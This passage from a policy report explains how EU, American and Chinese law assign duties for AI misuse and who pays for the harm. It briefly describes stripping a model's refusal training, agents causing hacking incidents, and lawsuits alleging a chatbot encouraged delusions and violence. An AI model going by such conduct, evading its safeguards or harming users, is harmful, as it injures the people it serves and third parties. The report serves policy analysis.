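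Some payment laws already follow this reasoning, and they apply whether or not the fraudster used AI. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account before they send a transfer in euros. Since October 2024, banks in Britain have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses for this kind of fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

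The principle is harder to apply when nobody knows the costs, as with biological weapons. DNA sellers can screen orders cheaply, but missing a single dangerous order could be so harmful that a developer's filters and classifiers would still be worth paying for.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A system is the finished product, such as a program for ranking job applicants, and may contain a general-purpose model from another company.

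| Role | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also test the model against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2, 2025 |
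| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, build in logging and human oversight, show that the system meets the rules | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep logs; some must also assess effects on fundamental rights | The same dates, according to the type of system |

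The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only providers of these models must look for and reduce dangers such as help with weapons. The high-risk rules mostly concern errors and unfairness in sensitive decisions, so they do little about deliberate misuse. The writing assistant in the fraud case would not count as high-risk.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the July amendments that postponed the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026. The amendments also added bans, in effect since December 2, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems built for that purpose and systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible because they lack reasonable safeguards. This is an unusually direct legal duty to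 prevent misuse, and a user's request for the material does not excuse the firm.

Transparency duties are divided the same way. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, providers must put machine-readable marks in synthetic media and text, while deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes. The disclosure duty began on August 2, 2026, but providers of generators already on sale had until December 2 to add the marks.

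The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So far it has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent incidents, including how they had changed their safeguards in response.

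The office may struggle to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify computation use and test results itself.

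National authorities, which will supervise many high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. The EU has therefore begun enforcing its rules for models well before most of its rules for applications.

### American states

Laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties mainly on large developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, identifies the laws' common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a published account of how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

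California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

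New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as a first among the states.

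None of these laws requires a particular classifier or data filter. AEI defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can and that a published commitment gives the state something to enforce. The argument is fair while nobody knows which safeguards will work best next year. But a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, and no state requires an outside audit before 2028.

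The definitions also leave out ordinary crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a "single incident". In California, financial damage must exceed $1 billion. If criminals used a model in 30,000 invoice frauds of $50,000 each, victims would lose $1.5 billion, but each fraud would be far below the threshold. This limit is sensible for a law about catastrophes, as long as other laws deal with the frauds.

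### Washington

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The federal government has relied on executive action, including an executive order on June 2, 2026, and the export controls that suspended Fable 5 later that month. On September 29, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, so compliance depends on the companies' concern for their reputation and their relations with the government.

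*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace these promises with legal duties. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would evaluate models.
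- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model. It also relies on independent evaluators.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Models would have to meet government standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering all of a developer's conduct. Because it includes internal use, it would address incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once.

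The choice of evaluator matters because a release requirement depends on the quality of its test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier regulatory blueprint, suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, given that there are only about five frontier developers. But the government would need enough staff to keep up with every release. Its testers could also be independent of the companies and still be subject to political influence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

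Earlier drafts would also have limited state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would have left model development to the federal government, while apparently giving states more room to regulate how models are used. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

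### China's rules on services

Chinese law places many duties on companies that offer AI services to the public. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their services generate. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Providers must also act against users who break the law. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register the algorithms. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China.

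Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 extend the duties to distribution. Generators must add visible labels to many kinds of synthetic content and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn viewers when a post is, or appears to be, synthetic. Users must declare synthetic content that they publish. These rules cover more of the chain than the American state laws do, and they give platforms a duty even if the generator's maker is unknown.

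The same system also serves censorship, because the content that services must block includes political material. A rule on public services in China has little effect on model weights that people download and run abroad, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Where the duties fall

| Law or proposal | Who has the main duties | Layer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model provider | Model, and deployment where the provider is also the host | Enforceable |
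| EU rules on high-risk systems | System provider and deployer | Application | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU bans on abusive imagery | Anyone who supplies or uses a banned system | Application and deployment | In effect |
| SB 53 | Large developers | Model and deployment | In force |
| RAISE Act, SB 315 | Large developers | Model and deployment | Start in 2027 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Frontier developers | Model and deployment | Proposals |
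| Chinese service and labelling rules | Service providers, platforms and users | Deployment, application and downstream | In force |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | The offender | Use | Proposal |

A modified open-weight model can be outside the scope of all these rules. Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's refusal training and publishes the result, and a criminal rents a server to run it. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of this. The hobbyist is also far below the American revenue thresholds.

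The original developer is responsible only for the version it published, and the company renting out the server did not develop the model, so that leaves only the criminal, whom the police may never find. Lowering the computation threshold would cover thousands of harmless hobbyists, so duties on commercial hosts and model-sharing sites look more practical. The EU's imagery bans already take a similar approach for one harm, since they apply to anyone who offers the abusive product, not just the company that trained the model.

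### Who pays when someone misuses a model

Liability lets victims recover their losses in court, and it can cover conduct that no regulator foresaw. The case for making developers liable for misuse is that they otherwise gain from every new user while third parties bear the losses. A developer that expected to pay damages would spend more on safeguards, and it knows better than any court which ones work. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties made this argument about incentives when they called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

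The objection to holding a model's developer liable is that the offender chose to commit the crime. Courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a customer's deliberate wrongdoing, especially if the product has many honest uses. Causation is also difficult to prove. If a fraudster could have written his note without help, the model added almost nothing to the loss. A victim would need evidence of how much the model helped, which even specialists struggle to measure.

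Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm from misuse even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Suppose a service brings its users $100 million of benefit and its developer $5 million of profit, and that misuse causes $8 million of harm that no reasonable safeguard would prevent. Strict liability would turn the profit into a $3 million loss. The developer could raise its prices, but it might instead withdraw a service that does far more good than harm. A negligence standard would avoid this, but courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable in a field where safeguards change every few months. Published frameworks and industry practice could help them decide.

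Neither standard deters catastrophic risks well, because a pandemic could cost more than any company can pay. For those risks, liability can therefore supplement advance testing but not replace it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other duties, but notes that the blueprint it reviewed left out a workable standard.

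Current proposals concentrate on harm that AI agents cause themselves, which only partly overlaps with misuse by users. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, but if a user deliberately orders an attack, the developer could argue that the model did what the user intended. The Trump administration also supports using liability to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*) expects this to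 lead to conflict over who pays.

Europe is about to apply a stricter rule to some harms. Its revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after December 9, 2026. A maker can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not by itself reduce what the victim can recover from the maker. But the directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company that pays a false invoice could not use it to recover the money.

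American courts may decide some questions of responsibility before Congress does. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026; Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

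These cases may test whether a company's general assurances about safety are promises a state can enforce, and whether courts treat a chatbot's answers as part of a product or as something closer to speech. Most of the alleged victims are ChatGPT users, so the suits mainly concern a product's alleged harm to its customers. The allegations about violence are closer to misuse because a user may have hurt someone else. If the states win only on the claim that OpenAI misled consumers, the courts might not decide whether a developer owes anything to the victim of a user's deliberate crime.
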